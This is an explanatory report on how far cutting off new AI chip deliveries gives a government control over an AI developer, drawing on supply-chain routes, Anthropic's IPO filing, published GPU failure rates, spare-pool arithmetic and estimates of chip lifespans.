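# Cutting off an AI developer's chip supply: how much control it gives a government

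## How chips reach an AI developer and why it keeps buying them

A resupply cutoff is a government measure that stops deliveries of new AI chips to a developer but leaves the chips it already uses running. Such a measure could matter because the companies that train the most capable AI models continually buy hardware to replace broken machines and outdated chips and to keep up with competitors that are adding capacity. Most of this hardware also crosses at least one border before it reaches the developer, and governments have long experience of stopping goods at borders. Whether a cutoff gives a government real control over an AI company on its own territory depends mainly on how quickly the company weakens once deliveries end.

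### What a developer buys

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon has a line called Trainium, and AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's. A server is the computer that holds accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. A cluster is a group of servers wired together to work on one job. A cluster for a frontier model can have tens of thousands of accelerators or more.

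Accelerators are the most expensive part of a cluster, but they need other equipment to work. Each one needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Switches and optical cables carry results between servers throughout a training run. The building has to supply electricity, around a gigawatt at the largest sites, and remove the resulting heat. A government could in principle delay a cluster by withholding transformers or cooling equipment, but accelerators are the more obvious target because very few firms make them and buyers cannot easily substitute anything else.

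A developer's chip stock is the accelerators it can use today, owned or rented. Its inflow is the accelerators and parts that arrive in a given period. A resupply cutoff stops the inflow but leaves the existing stock in place.

### The route of one accelerator

Engineers in the United States do most of the design work for an Nvidia GPU that ends up in a US data centre. The first border crossing is electronic, when the design files go to Taiwan. There TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, spends several months building the circuits on silicon wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea, and its shipment to Taiwan is the second crossing. Packaging, also done in Taiwan, mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a common base so that they work as one component.

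The finished accelerator then goes to a server maker, usually a Taiwanese company such as Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron. Several of these companies assemble servers in Mexico, so the accelerator makes a third crossing from Taiwan to Mexico and a fourth from Mexico to the United States. If the server is assembled in Taiwan, the third crossing takes it directly to the United States. On either route, US customs officers can inspect the hardware only at the last crossing. Taiwan, South Korea and, for servers assembled there, Mexico control the earlier borders.

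Some of this work has moved to the United States. TSMC's plant in Arizona produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs in October 2025, though the wafers then still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Foxconn assembles AI servers in Texas, and Supermicro does so in California. But the US Commerce Department concluded, in an investigation that ended in December 2025, that US capacity to make chips and some of the tools for making them "is insufficient to meet domestic demand". A presidential proclamation the following month gives this conclusion, and the law firm White & Case summarises the proclamation in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

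In the first half of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, which include AI servers (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). Mexico supplied about 40% of US AI server imports this year, and servers have passed cars as its largest export to the United States. The 40% share comes from 台灣大紀元's *墨西哥為何成美國AI霸權關鍵？*, an article in the Taiwan edition of the Epoch Times that relays foreign press reports, so it is best read as approximate.

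For the other countries, the available figures cover all goods, and AI hardware is one of several drivers. Taiwan has overtaken China as a supplier of goods to the United States, which Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026) attributes to AI hardware. Vietnam is also gaining. Tapia (2026), in *México domina envíos a EU por 298,000 mdd*, links the shift to a 23% fall in US purchases from China, which sent orders for semiconductors, servers and phones to other Asian suppliers.

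The inflow is also growing quickly. US imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion between June and July 2026, and imports of computer accessories rose by $6.6 billion, according to *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). Total goods imports reached a record $365 billion in October, which *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes to the push for AI.

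The number of processing units arriving from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24% from a year earlier, while value more than doubled. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) takes these figures from the census, but it was published by CCIA, a technology industry lobby group that uses them to argue against tariffs. The figures also suggest, though CCIA does not discuss this, that a great deal of computing power now arrives in a fairly small number of very expensive machines, which should make it easier for a government imposing a cutoff to find and hold at the border.

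The US government is already trying to influence the Mexican leg of the route. Mainly out of concern about Chinese components, it has reportedly pressed Mexico to tighten its rules of origin for AI hardware, which set how much of a product must come from North America. *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mexico responded by opening consultations with the Taiwanese server makers.

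### Who owns the machines

AI developers rent many of the chips they use. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is selling shares to the public, so US law requires it to describe its business and risks to investors, and it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. OpenAI, its closest rival, has put off its own listing until 2027, so there is no comparable document from it yet.

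Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the data centres and GPUs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It has also signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic spends far less on its own purchases. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

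Anthropic is trying to depend less on the big cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the site, secure the power and run the building, and Anthropic mostly leases the chips inside rather than owning them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Lenders finance the partners. The research group Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of loans from five companies for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack, the firm that rents the sites, stops paying.

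Customs paperwork complicates a cutoff because it need not name the developer. The importer of record is the company legally answerable to customs for a shipment, and for a rack of servers on its way to Anthropic, that could be a server maker, a cloud provider or a leasing firm. The declarations that US customs already collects on advanced chips don't solve the problem. An importer who wants relief from the 2026 chip tariff has to declare a type of use, such as "US data centers", and White & Case notes that the instructions did not say how to prove even that. To stop one developer from getting new chips, a government would have to make importers name the final user or order cloud companies to stop adding capacity for that customer.

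Even then, a cloud company could reassign machines it already has from other customers to the restricted developer, without anything crossing a border. There is also an active market for short-term computing. Anthropic spent $5 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, enough to turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So a developer that can afford it can expand its stock from inside the country for a while.

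Renting has a weakness too, because a developer loses the machines when the lease ends, even if they still work. An owner facing its own shortage may not want to renew.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its suppliers

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic, also invest in it, buy from it and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They can also learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders.

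*Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic relies on a handful of mainly East Asian companies for the processors and memory behind much of its computing. *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險* (翁, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, says Anthropic names the concentration of chip production in Taiwan as a risk because of natural disasters and geopolitics, and says high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and the United States is in short supply.

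Anthropic's main protection is software it has built to spread its work across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, so that a dispute with one supplier need not stop the company. This helps much less against a government, because TSMC manufactures the leading chips in all four families, they all need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same few makers, and the machines built with them enter the country through the same customs service.

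### Why the buying never stops

Some new chips replace hardware that fails. Two Nvidia engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026), write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that in a fleet of more than 10,000 GPUs, even a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees trouble every day. Many of those faults need only a restart or a repair. The relevant measure for a cutoff is attrition, the share of the stock that fails permanently each year and is not replaced.

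Other purchases replace chips that still work but are no longer worth the electricity and floor space they use, because a newer model can do far more computing with the same amount of each. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design TPUs, run for five years, which suggests roughly how long the parties expect the hardware to be worth running.

The rest of the buying is for growth, which currently seems to be by far the largest part. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of just over $22 billion a year. Its purchase and lease obligations for the 12 months from the end of September come to $70.7 billion, out of a total of $900.9 billion that stretches to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the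 obligations include some things other than computing and accountants spread lease costs over time. But no plausible rate of breakage explains a threefold jump. Anthropic also says that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, and that it has underestimated its needs before.

Lead times make growth especially easy to disrupt. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and says its strategy is to commit to buildings early and chips later. Some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years and require some payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. A cutoff between the two commitments could leave the company paying for data centres without chips.

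### What a government can stop, and what that costs

Import controls use bans, quotas, licences or tariffs to regulate what enters a country. Export controls regulate what leaves, usually by requiring a licence first, and can cover designs and software as well as goods. Under customs control, officials at the border check declarations, collect duties and hold shipments that break the rules.

A single chip can require a customs declaration, a tariff payment and an export licence. As White & Case reads the rules of January 2026, an Nvidia H200 made abroad for a Chinese buyer must enter the United States for testing before it can go to China. The importer must declare the chip to customs, pay a 25% tariff and have an export licence before the chip leaves again. The same chip bound for a US data centre is exempt from the tariff because of its end use, but the importer must still declare it to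 customs.

The effect of stopping deliveries comes down to simple arithmetic. If S is the stock at the start of a year, a the rate of attrition and I the inflow, then the stock a year later is

S × (1 − a) + I

and a cutoff sets I to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers have 100,000 accelerators each, that 5% fail for good every year, and that one developer loses its inflow while the other doubles its stock annually. After two years the developer under the cutoff still has about 90,000 machines. It can train nearly as large a model as it could on the first day. Its rival has 400,000, and they are probably better chips. The first developer has lost a tenth of its hardware and more than three quarters of its standing relative to the other.

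If chip deliveries stop, an AI developer can keep running the machines it already has. How much it loses, and how soon, depends on how quickly those machines fail or wear out, how fast its rivals grow, and whether it has spare machines, rented capacity or partners abroad. The real attrition rate could be well above or below 5%. A government that wants to halt dangerous work cares mostly about the loss of hardware, while one that wants a threat serious enough to change a company's behaviour may get more from the prospect of the company falling behind its rivals.

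## Meta's training clusters: how often the hardware fails

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they lose to failure, but some publish how often their training jobs stop. Meta has published some of the most detailed figures, first for the run that produced its Llama 3 model and then, in 2026, for a job about twice as large. Most of the stoppages probably didn't permanently disable a chip, so counting each one as a lost chip would make it seem that a cluster lasts only a few years.

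### Two Meta training jobs

In a large training job, thousands of GPUs each work on part of the model or part of the data, and they exchange results every few seconds. If one stops working, the rest usually can't continue. Engineers therefore regularly save a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint. After a fault, they swap in a working server, load the last checkpoint and start again. An interruption is any fault that forces them to do this, whether the cause is a dead chip or a software bug.

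*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It blamed faulty GPUs for 148. (The paper gives this share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%, and the counts in its table add up to 419.) The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

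*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and hardware again caused 78% of them. At eight GPUs per server, the rate for the Llama 3 run was about 3.8. The rate has therefore fallen by roughly 40%, and the causes have changed even more.

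| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | 2026 job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal links (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Wrong or corrupted numbers | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
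| Solid-state drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| All causes, including those not shown | 419 | 678 |

Memory is now the top cause of interruptions, and faulty GPUs have dropped to fourth place. Meta credits its work on specific failure modes and its "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The work on failure modes would help a developer facing a cutoff. The benefit of isolation is less clear, because it stops a faulty GPU from interrupting the job again, but the developer has still lost that GPU if nobody can repair it.

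At 100,000 GPUs, Meta sees a failure every 18 minutes. Scaling up the smaller job's failure rate would predict one about every 50 minutes, so something besides the number of machines seems to matter, perhaps the network that joins GPUs in several buildings. A full restart at that size takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 44% of the time for training.

### From interruptions to dead chips

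To turn the 148 GPU faults into a yearly rate, divide by the number of GPUs and scale 54 days up to a year:

148 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 6.1% a year

Adding the 72 memory faults gives about 9%, and counting all 419 interruptions gives 17%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the widest count and gets one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about six years of running. That count suits its purpose of estimating how often a huge job would stop, but it would greatly understate how long an H100 lasts because it includes interruptions caused by software bugs and bad cables.

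Even the 6% figure counts all 148 faults as destroyed GPUs. Meta doesn't say how many needed a new part and how many needed only a reset. It says automation handled nearly all the interruptions, but automation can restart a job on other machines and leave the broken one waiting for repair. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 89 of 99 failures in one large deployment resolved automatically, which likewise doesn't show how many needed a new part.

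Other operators' records help to narrow it down. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that leave the hardware usable from those that require a reset, a repair or a replacement. In the measurements it cites, restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Applying these shares roughly to the 6% would leave between 1.6% and 4.7% a year that a restart would not fix. However, neither share is specific to GPU faults, and some of the remaining failures would have needed only a reset.

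ByteDance's count suggests that outright GPU loss is rare. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, logged incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months. Overloaded CPUs and exhausted main memory made up 21% of incidents, and engineers stopping jobs to change code or data made up 17%. A GPU was unavailable in only 76 incidents and had a memory error in 188, together about 0.5% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the largest category, at 36%, was a general error from Nvidia's software layer that either a faulty chip or faulty code can cause. When Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses in their largest jobs, 41 came from users' code.

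Counting the machines that operators remove wouldn't measure attrition either. When ByteDance can't quickly find the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspect machines, most of them presumably healthy, because a long search would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

A few bad servers can also cause a large share of failures. Meta traced the 37 interruptions from wrong or corrupted numbers to seven servers. In Meta's research clusters, engineers looked for "lemon nodes", servers that fail repeatedly. Removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). A developer under a cutoff could do the same, and would have far fewer interruptions after giving up a small number of machines.

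The 2026 job allows another rough estimate. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and again assuming eight GPUs to a server, its 678 interruptions would have taken about 74 days. The 50 faulty GPUs then amount to 0.8% a year, or about 3% with the 155 memory faults included. Some of those faults will also have needed only a reset, but the count may miss some GPUs that Meta isolated early.

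### What IBM and the University of Illinois counted

IBM's numbers look much worse than Meta's, but IBM counted crashed servers, each of which holds eight GPUs. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed in an average month over two years, and 5% in the worst case. The average rate works out to roughly 24% of servers a year. If every crash came from a single dead GPU, that would be 3% of GPUs.

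The board that carries the GPUs caused the most crashes, followed by the links and switches that connect the GPUs. Ordinary memory modules also caused some. The crash count also leaves out GPUs that failed without crashing the server. IBM's most common fault overall was a slow internal link, which a reset fixed at least 95% of the time.

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later Huawei study, cites the figure as 2–5% of machines having hardware failures each month. This makes the failure rate sound worse because it doesn't distinguish an average month from the worst one.

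The most direct evidence comes from the University of Illinois, where researchers recorded both errors and replacements. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors and the H100s had 1,821. Over the same periods, staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start up, or one for about every 3,700 critical errors, and two H100s with memory faults that the chip's own repair mechanism could not fix. The annual replacement rate was about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s.

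These rates may be lower than a frontier developer would see. The H100 rate is based on only six replacements, so the true figure could easily be several times higher. The GPUs were also used less heavily than they would be in a big training run, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

The two H100 failures show how worn-out memory can disable an otherwise working GPU. Each GPU has up to 512 spare rows of memory cells. When a row goes bad, the chip switches to a spare at the next reset, but once the usable spares run out, the repair fails. The H100s in the study had 2.4 times as much memory as the A100s but no more spare rows, and each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors about 3.2 times as often. This fits Meta's finding that memory is now the top cause of interruptions. It is also some reason to expect more permanent losses as GPUs age, although 146 days is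 too short to show this.

GPUs have failed at much higher rates before. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its rate of hardware loss from Titan, a US government supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which GATE converts to roughly 30% a year. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, so age alone doesn't explain the early losses. Modern GPUs seem to be much more durable, but a developer that had just filled its data centres with a new GPU model when a cutoff began couldn't be sure that model would last.

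If the operator can still get parts and repairs, permanent losses of 1% to 3% a year look more likely than 6% for H100-class machines in heavy use.

### How a broken server returns to work

Before a fault can be repaired, it has to be detected. Nvidia's driver, the software that lets a computer control its GPUs, reports numbered fault codes, and monitoring software watches for them. The operator of the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) relies mainly on these codes, which indicate GPUs that drop out, memory errors and broken links between GPUs. Other faults need separate monitoring.

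The operator then takes the server out of service so that it gets no new jobs, and diagnoses the fault. This often begins with a reset or a reboot. If that doesn't help, engineers run longer tests, some of which need the whole machine to be idle. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator with two Meta engineers among its authors, uses 30 minutes for an automated repair and three days for a manual one. These numbers are illustrative, but it is standard to send a server to a technician only when the automated repair fails. Either kind of repair can leave the fault in place, so operators also record repeat failures and eventually retire the worst servers.

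Repairing a hardware fault may require the vendor. IBM's staff replace ordinary memory modules themselves, which gets a server back fairly quickly. When the GPU board or the switches connecting the GPUs fail, IBM has to remove the system, and the vendor usually repairs or replaces it. The operator tests the repaired machine before using it again.

Microsoft found that this outside help was the main limit on repair time. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of up to 2,144 accelerators of a new type. The cluster at first had more than five disruptions a day. Microsoft automated almost everything around the repair. The software isolates a faulty server, restarts the job elsewhere, and then tries a set of fixes. If those fail, it files a ticket with the team that runs Microsoft's cloud machines, whose systems replace the broken machine. The replacement must pass tests before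 it joins the cluster.

Between March and August 2025, average detection time fell from 27 hours to 35 minutes, and testing time fell from 29 hours to about four and a half, cutting the total from 56 hours to five. The five-hour total applies only if a replacement is immediately available, and a cutoff would remove that replacement. Microsoft says the real repair time depends mainly on the outside servicing schedule for the accelerators, which its own automation couldn't shorten.

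Vendor support also includes firmware, the low-level software built into chips, drives and network cards. *TrainMover* (2024) notes that training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and firmware or driver updates. Many of Meta's drive failures in the 2026 job came from a firmware bug that locked the drives in read-only mode. In Illinois, newer drivers appear to have made two troublesome parts of the GPU system more stable. A developer that lost these updates could keep running its hardware, but it would have to tolerate such bugs or work around them.

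An import ban would stop replacement boards at the border, including boards returning from repair abroad, but Nvidia, as a US company, could still send software and engineers to a US customer. To cut off that support too, the government would need a separate order aimed at Nvidia.

### How long the spares last

A spare pool delays the effect of a cutoff. If S is the number of accelerators in use, P the number of spares and a the yearly attrition rate, the pool lasts

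P / (a × S) years

At 6% annual attrition, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 6,000 a year, or 500 a month, so 2,000 spares would last four months. After that, capacity would fall by about 0.5% a month. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. It assumes the same number of failures each month, which slightly overstates the losses because a shrinking fleet has fewer machines left to fail.

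| Attrition per year | Accelerators lost per month | How long 2,000 spares last | Still in use after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (H100 replacements in Illinois) | 67 | 30 months | 100,000 |
| 3% | 250 | 8 months | 99,000 |
| 6% (every "faulty GPU" in the Llama 3 run) | 500 | 4 months | 96,000 |
| 9% (the same plus memory faults) | 750 | under 3 months | 93,000 |
| 30% (Titan) | 2,500 | under 1 month | 72,000 |

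Excluding Titan, the developer would lose only 7% of its fleet in the first year even in the worst case. A government therefore could not rely on hardware failures to stop a training programme within months.

Operators often keep a larger reserve than the 2% in this example. IBM holds back about 10% of its servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a much smaller project that had hardware trouble almost every week, kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. With a 10% pool and 6% annual attrition, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators could replace its dead ones for 20 months. However, operators size these pools mainly to cover machines that are away for repair. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need 5% extra capacity just to cover such downtime, so not all of the pool is free to replace dead machines.

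A very small pool of spare servers is enough only while new parts keep arriving. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers could manage with 480 spare servers, under 0.4% of the total, if 20 servers failed an hour and each was replaced within a day. If no failed server were repaired or replaced, the spares would run out in 24 hours. That is much worse than a developer should expect, since most failed servers need only a restart or a repair, but a developer with so few spares would still have much less time than one that keeps as many as IBM does.

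Once the spares are gone, software can reduce the damage. Meta has changed its largest jobs so that a faulty GPU stops only its own group of a few thousand, while the other groups keep training. Salpekar and colleagues found that this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80% on about 100,000 GPUs. They designed the method for groups that return after a few minutes, but it shows that training can continue with some of the hardware missing.

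Chip failures can be even less disruptive when a finished model is serving customers than during training. Li and colleagues built a system at Huawei for cases where a failed chip may never come back into service. It moves users' requests to the remaining chips in about 10 seconds. In their tests on the large Chinese model DeepSeek V3, losing 1/32 of the model's specialised sub-networks barely affected its accuracy.

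### Stripping dead machines, and the cheap parts that stop expensive ones

A dead accelerator in an eight-GPU server can also put the seven working ones out of use, which the calculations above ignore. Suppose 6% of the 100,000 accelerators in the fleet die, spread at random across 12,500 servers. The chance that a server still has all eight working is 0.94⁸, or about 61%, so nearly 4,900 servers would have at least one dead GPU. If the developer needed complete servers for its training job, it would lose 39% of its capacity rather than 6%.

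The remedy is to strip some servers for parts to repair others. The 6,000 failed GPUs would fill only 750 servers, so if technicians could move every working GPU into a complete machine, 11,750 servers would run normally. The stripped servers would also supply power units, drives, network cards and ordinary memory. Real failures cluster in bad servers, which makes repairs easier than if they were spread at random. A server with seven working GPUs can still run smaller jobs.

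IBM relies on its vendor for GPU boards, which suggests that many operators would have to learn this work. They would also need the right tools and tests, and a developer that rents its machines would need the owner's permission. Stripping can't fix an accelerator with worn-out memory, because the memory and the processor form one component and a technician can't move good memory from one dead GPU to another. Memory is now the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's job, so this limits how much a developer could salvage.

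A fault in a cheaper part can hold up hardware worth far more than the part itself. At IBM, a training job on 768 GPUs once slowed down almost threefold. Engineers checked all 96 servers and found one with a faulty power card. That server had cut its power use to prevent damage, which slowed the others.

Optical links carry the same risk. A transceiver at each end of an optical cable converts electrical signals into light and back. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) write in *MCCL* that a failed link, network card or transceiver can halt an entire job. They cite an estimate that even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. Links can also degrade without failing. In their simulations, one slow link held back the whole exchange of data between GPUs until the software found a new route.

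The five-year lifetime is an assumption, and Meta had far fewer failures than it implies. Switches and cables interrupted the Llama 3 training run 35 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,400 such interruptions a year, some of which would need only a reset. A stock of a few thousand transceivers and cables, along with some switches, would probably last a year or more, and would cost far less than the same number of accelerators. A developer that feared a cutoff should probably buy these parts first. If the order covered only finished accelerators, the developer could keep buying these parts after the cutoff began.

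## Nvidia's A100 and H100: how long a chip stays useful

If only 1% to 3% of AI chips fail for good each year, most of a developer's chips would still work after a cutoff of several years, though they might no longer be worth running. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks and nobody can repair it. Its economic life ends when it costs more to run than it earns, and its frontier life ends when developers stop using it to train their largest models. Much of the public argument about how long AI chips last comes from confusing these three lifespans.

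Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and H100, released in 2022, were each its main AI product for only two or three years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold at least 700,000 A100s in 2022 and fewer than 200,000 in 2023, when it sold about 890,000 H100s. These figures exclude the versions made for China. The next generation, Blackwell, largely displaced the H100 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

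### The claim that GPUs last three years

Sceptics of the AI industry often say that GPUs in heavy use last one to three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the figure to an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware. The article quoted a social media post by an anonymous investor, who was quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect thought a GPU under constant heavy use would last "three years at most".

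The investor's screenshot resembles others from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke suspects that these insiders have a reason to sound surer than they are. This suspicion is also partly guesswork, but the quotation includes no failure counts, which an architect with access to Google's records could presumably have given.

The counts that do exist, such as the low replacement rates at the University of Illinois, suggest a longer physical life. Goedecke looks at the Titan supercomputer, whose cabinets were cooled from the bottom. In the lowest and coolest cage, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years, and from just over 60% to more than 90% survived six, depending on their position within the cage. *GATE* takes a much shorter average life, 2.8 years, from the same machine, presumably in part because it also includes the hotter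 cages.

Goedecke concedes that newer GPUs draw more power than Titan's did and could wear out faster. The oldest H100s are only about four years old, so nobody yet knows how many will still work after seven or eight years.

### Old chips still at work

In October 2025 Amin Vahdat, the Google vice president in charge of its AI infrastructure, said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs "have 100 percent utilization". The remark appears in *Surviving the AI Sprint*, an edited transcript from the investment firm a16z. Vahdat is a much better source than an anonymous architect because he spoke on the record about machines he is responsible for. But he didn't say how many of the original TPUs are left, and the remaining ones could all be in use even if half the original chips were gone. He also said that customers prefer the newest generation but "take whatever they can get", so the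 heavy use partly reflects a shortage.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, similarly said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server, apart from ones that failed, because customers still wanted them. Some of those customers do scientific calculations that need more precise arithmetic than Blackwell chips offer. Garman's remarks come from Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), which a software agent wrote, so the exact wording may be unreliable, but Goedecke reports the same claim.

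Garman sells computing time on these servers, so he has an interest in making old hardware sound valuable. Epoch AI estimates that about three quarters of the computing power of the A100's generation arrived after 2021, so most of it was around four years old or younger when he spoke. His statement is good evidence against a three-year economic life at AWS, but it can't show that an A100 will be worth running for eight years.

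### What a depreciation schedule shows

Companies depreciate the machines they buy, which means they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate GPUs and related hardware over roughly five or six years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gives the same range for AWS's chips, servers and networking gear in his latest letter to shareholders.

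The choice of depreciation schedule can greatly change reported profit. A $30,000 accelerator adds $5,000 a year to expenses over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. The company has paid the same amount either way, and the chip runs just as well. The schedule reflects how long managers expect the hardware to be useful, but the company can keep running a chip after its book value reaches zero, or scrap it earlier and write off its remaining book value.

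Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks the depreciation schedules are much too long. He estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and calls the practice a common form of fraud (Ma 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. In the figures he gave Tully, an H100 earns a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth.

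Brightman's test requires a chip's revenue to cover its running costs, its purchase price spread over several years, and a return for investors. A chip can fail that test and still earn more than it costs to run. Rental prices help show the difference. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post by Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at the university.

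An H100 rented at that price for every hour of the year would bring in about $18,400. It draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If electricity cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and cooling added 30%, the year's power bill would be about $1,650. Staff, space and repairs cost extra, but those costs would have to be very large to use up the rest of the revenue. Much of the cost in Brightman's calculation is probably the purchase price, which the owner has already paid.

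An A100 rented for every hour of the same year would bring in about $11,800, close to the $12,000 that Epoch AI lists as its price. Few GPUs are rented that constantly, and the server around the GPU also costs money, but these are still large earnings for a design that was five years old.

Kshirsagar draws the opposite conclusion from the same prices. H100 rents had fallen from more than $8 an hour, and he argues that rents for both chips had dropped to operating cost plus a small margin. He expects new generations of chips to arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones. The power bill above makes it doubtful that the margin was small, and the market has since moved against his forecast, with GPU rental prices rising about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

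Five or six years therefore looks like a reasonable estimate of a chip's economic life while demand stays this strong. A glut of new chips could shorten that life, but a developer cut off from resupply couldn't buy them.

### When a chip stops training the largest models

In March 2025 Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for the largest training runs. It counted a model as "frontier" if, when published, it was among the ten models trained with the most computing. For each chip design, Epoch AI measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It excluded designs used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still use them again. Of the past gaps between frontier runs on the same design, 95% were shorter than seven months.

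Five qualifying designs were at least as new as the V100, the A100's predecessor. Their median frontier life was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for all notable models, including much smaller ones, and got a median of 2.1 years for the newer designs. This lower figure mostly reflects less popular chips that few developers adopted, so it is a poor guide to the A100 or H100.

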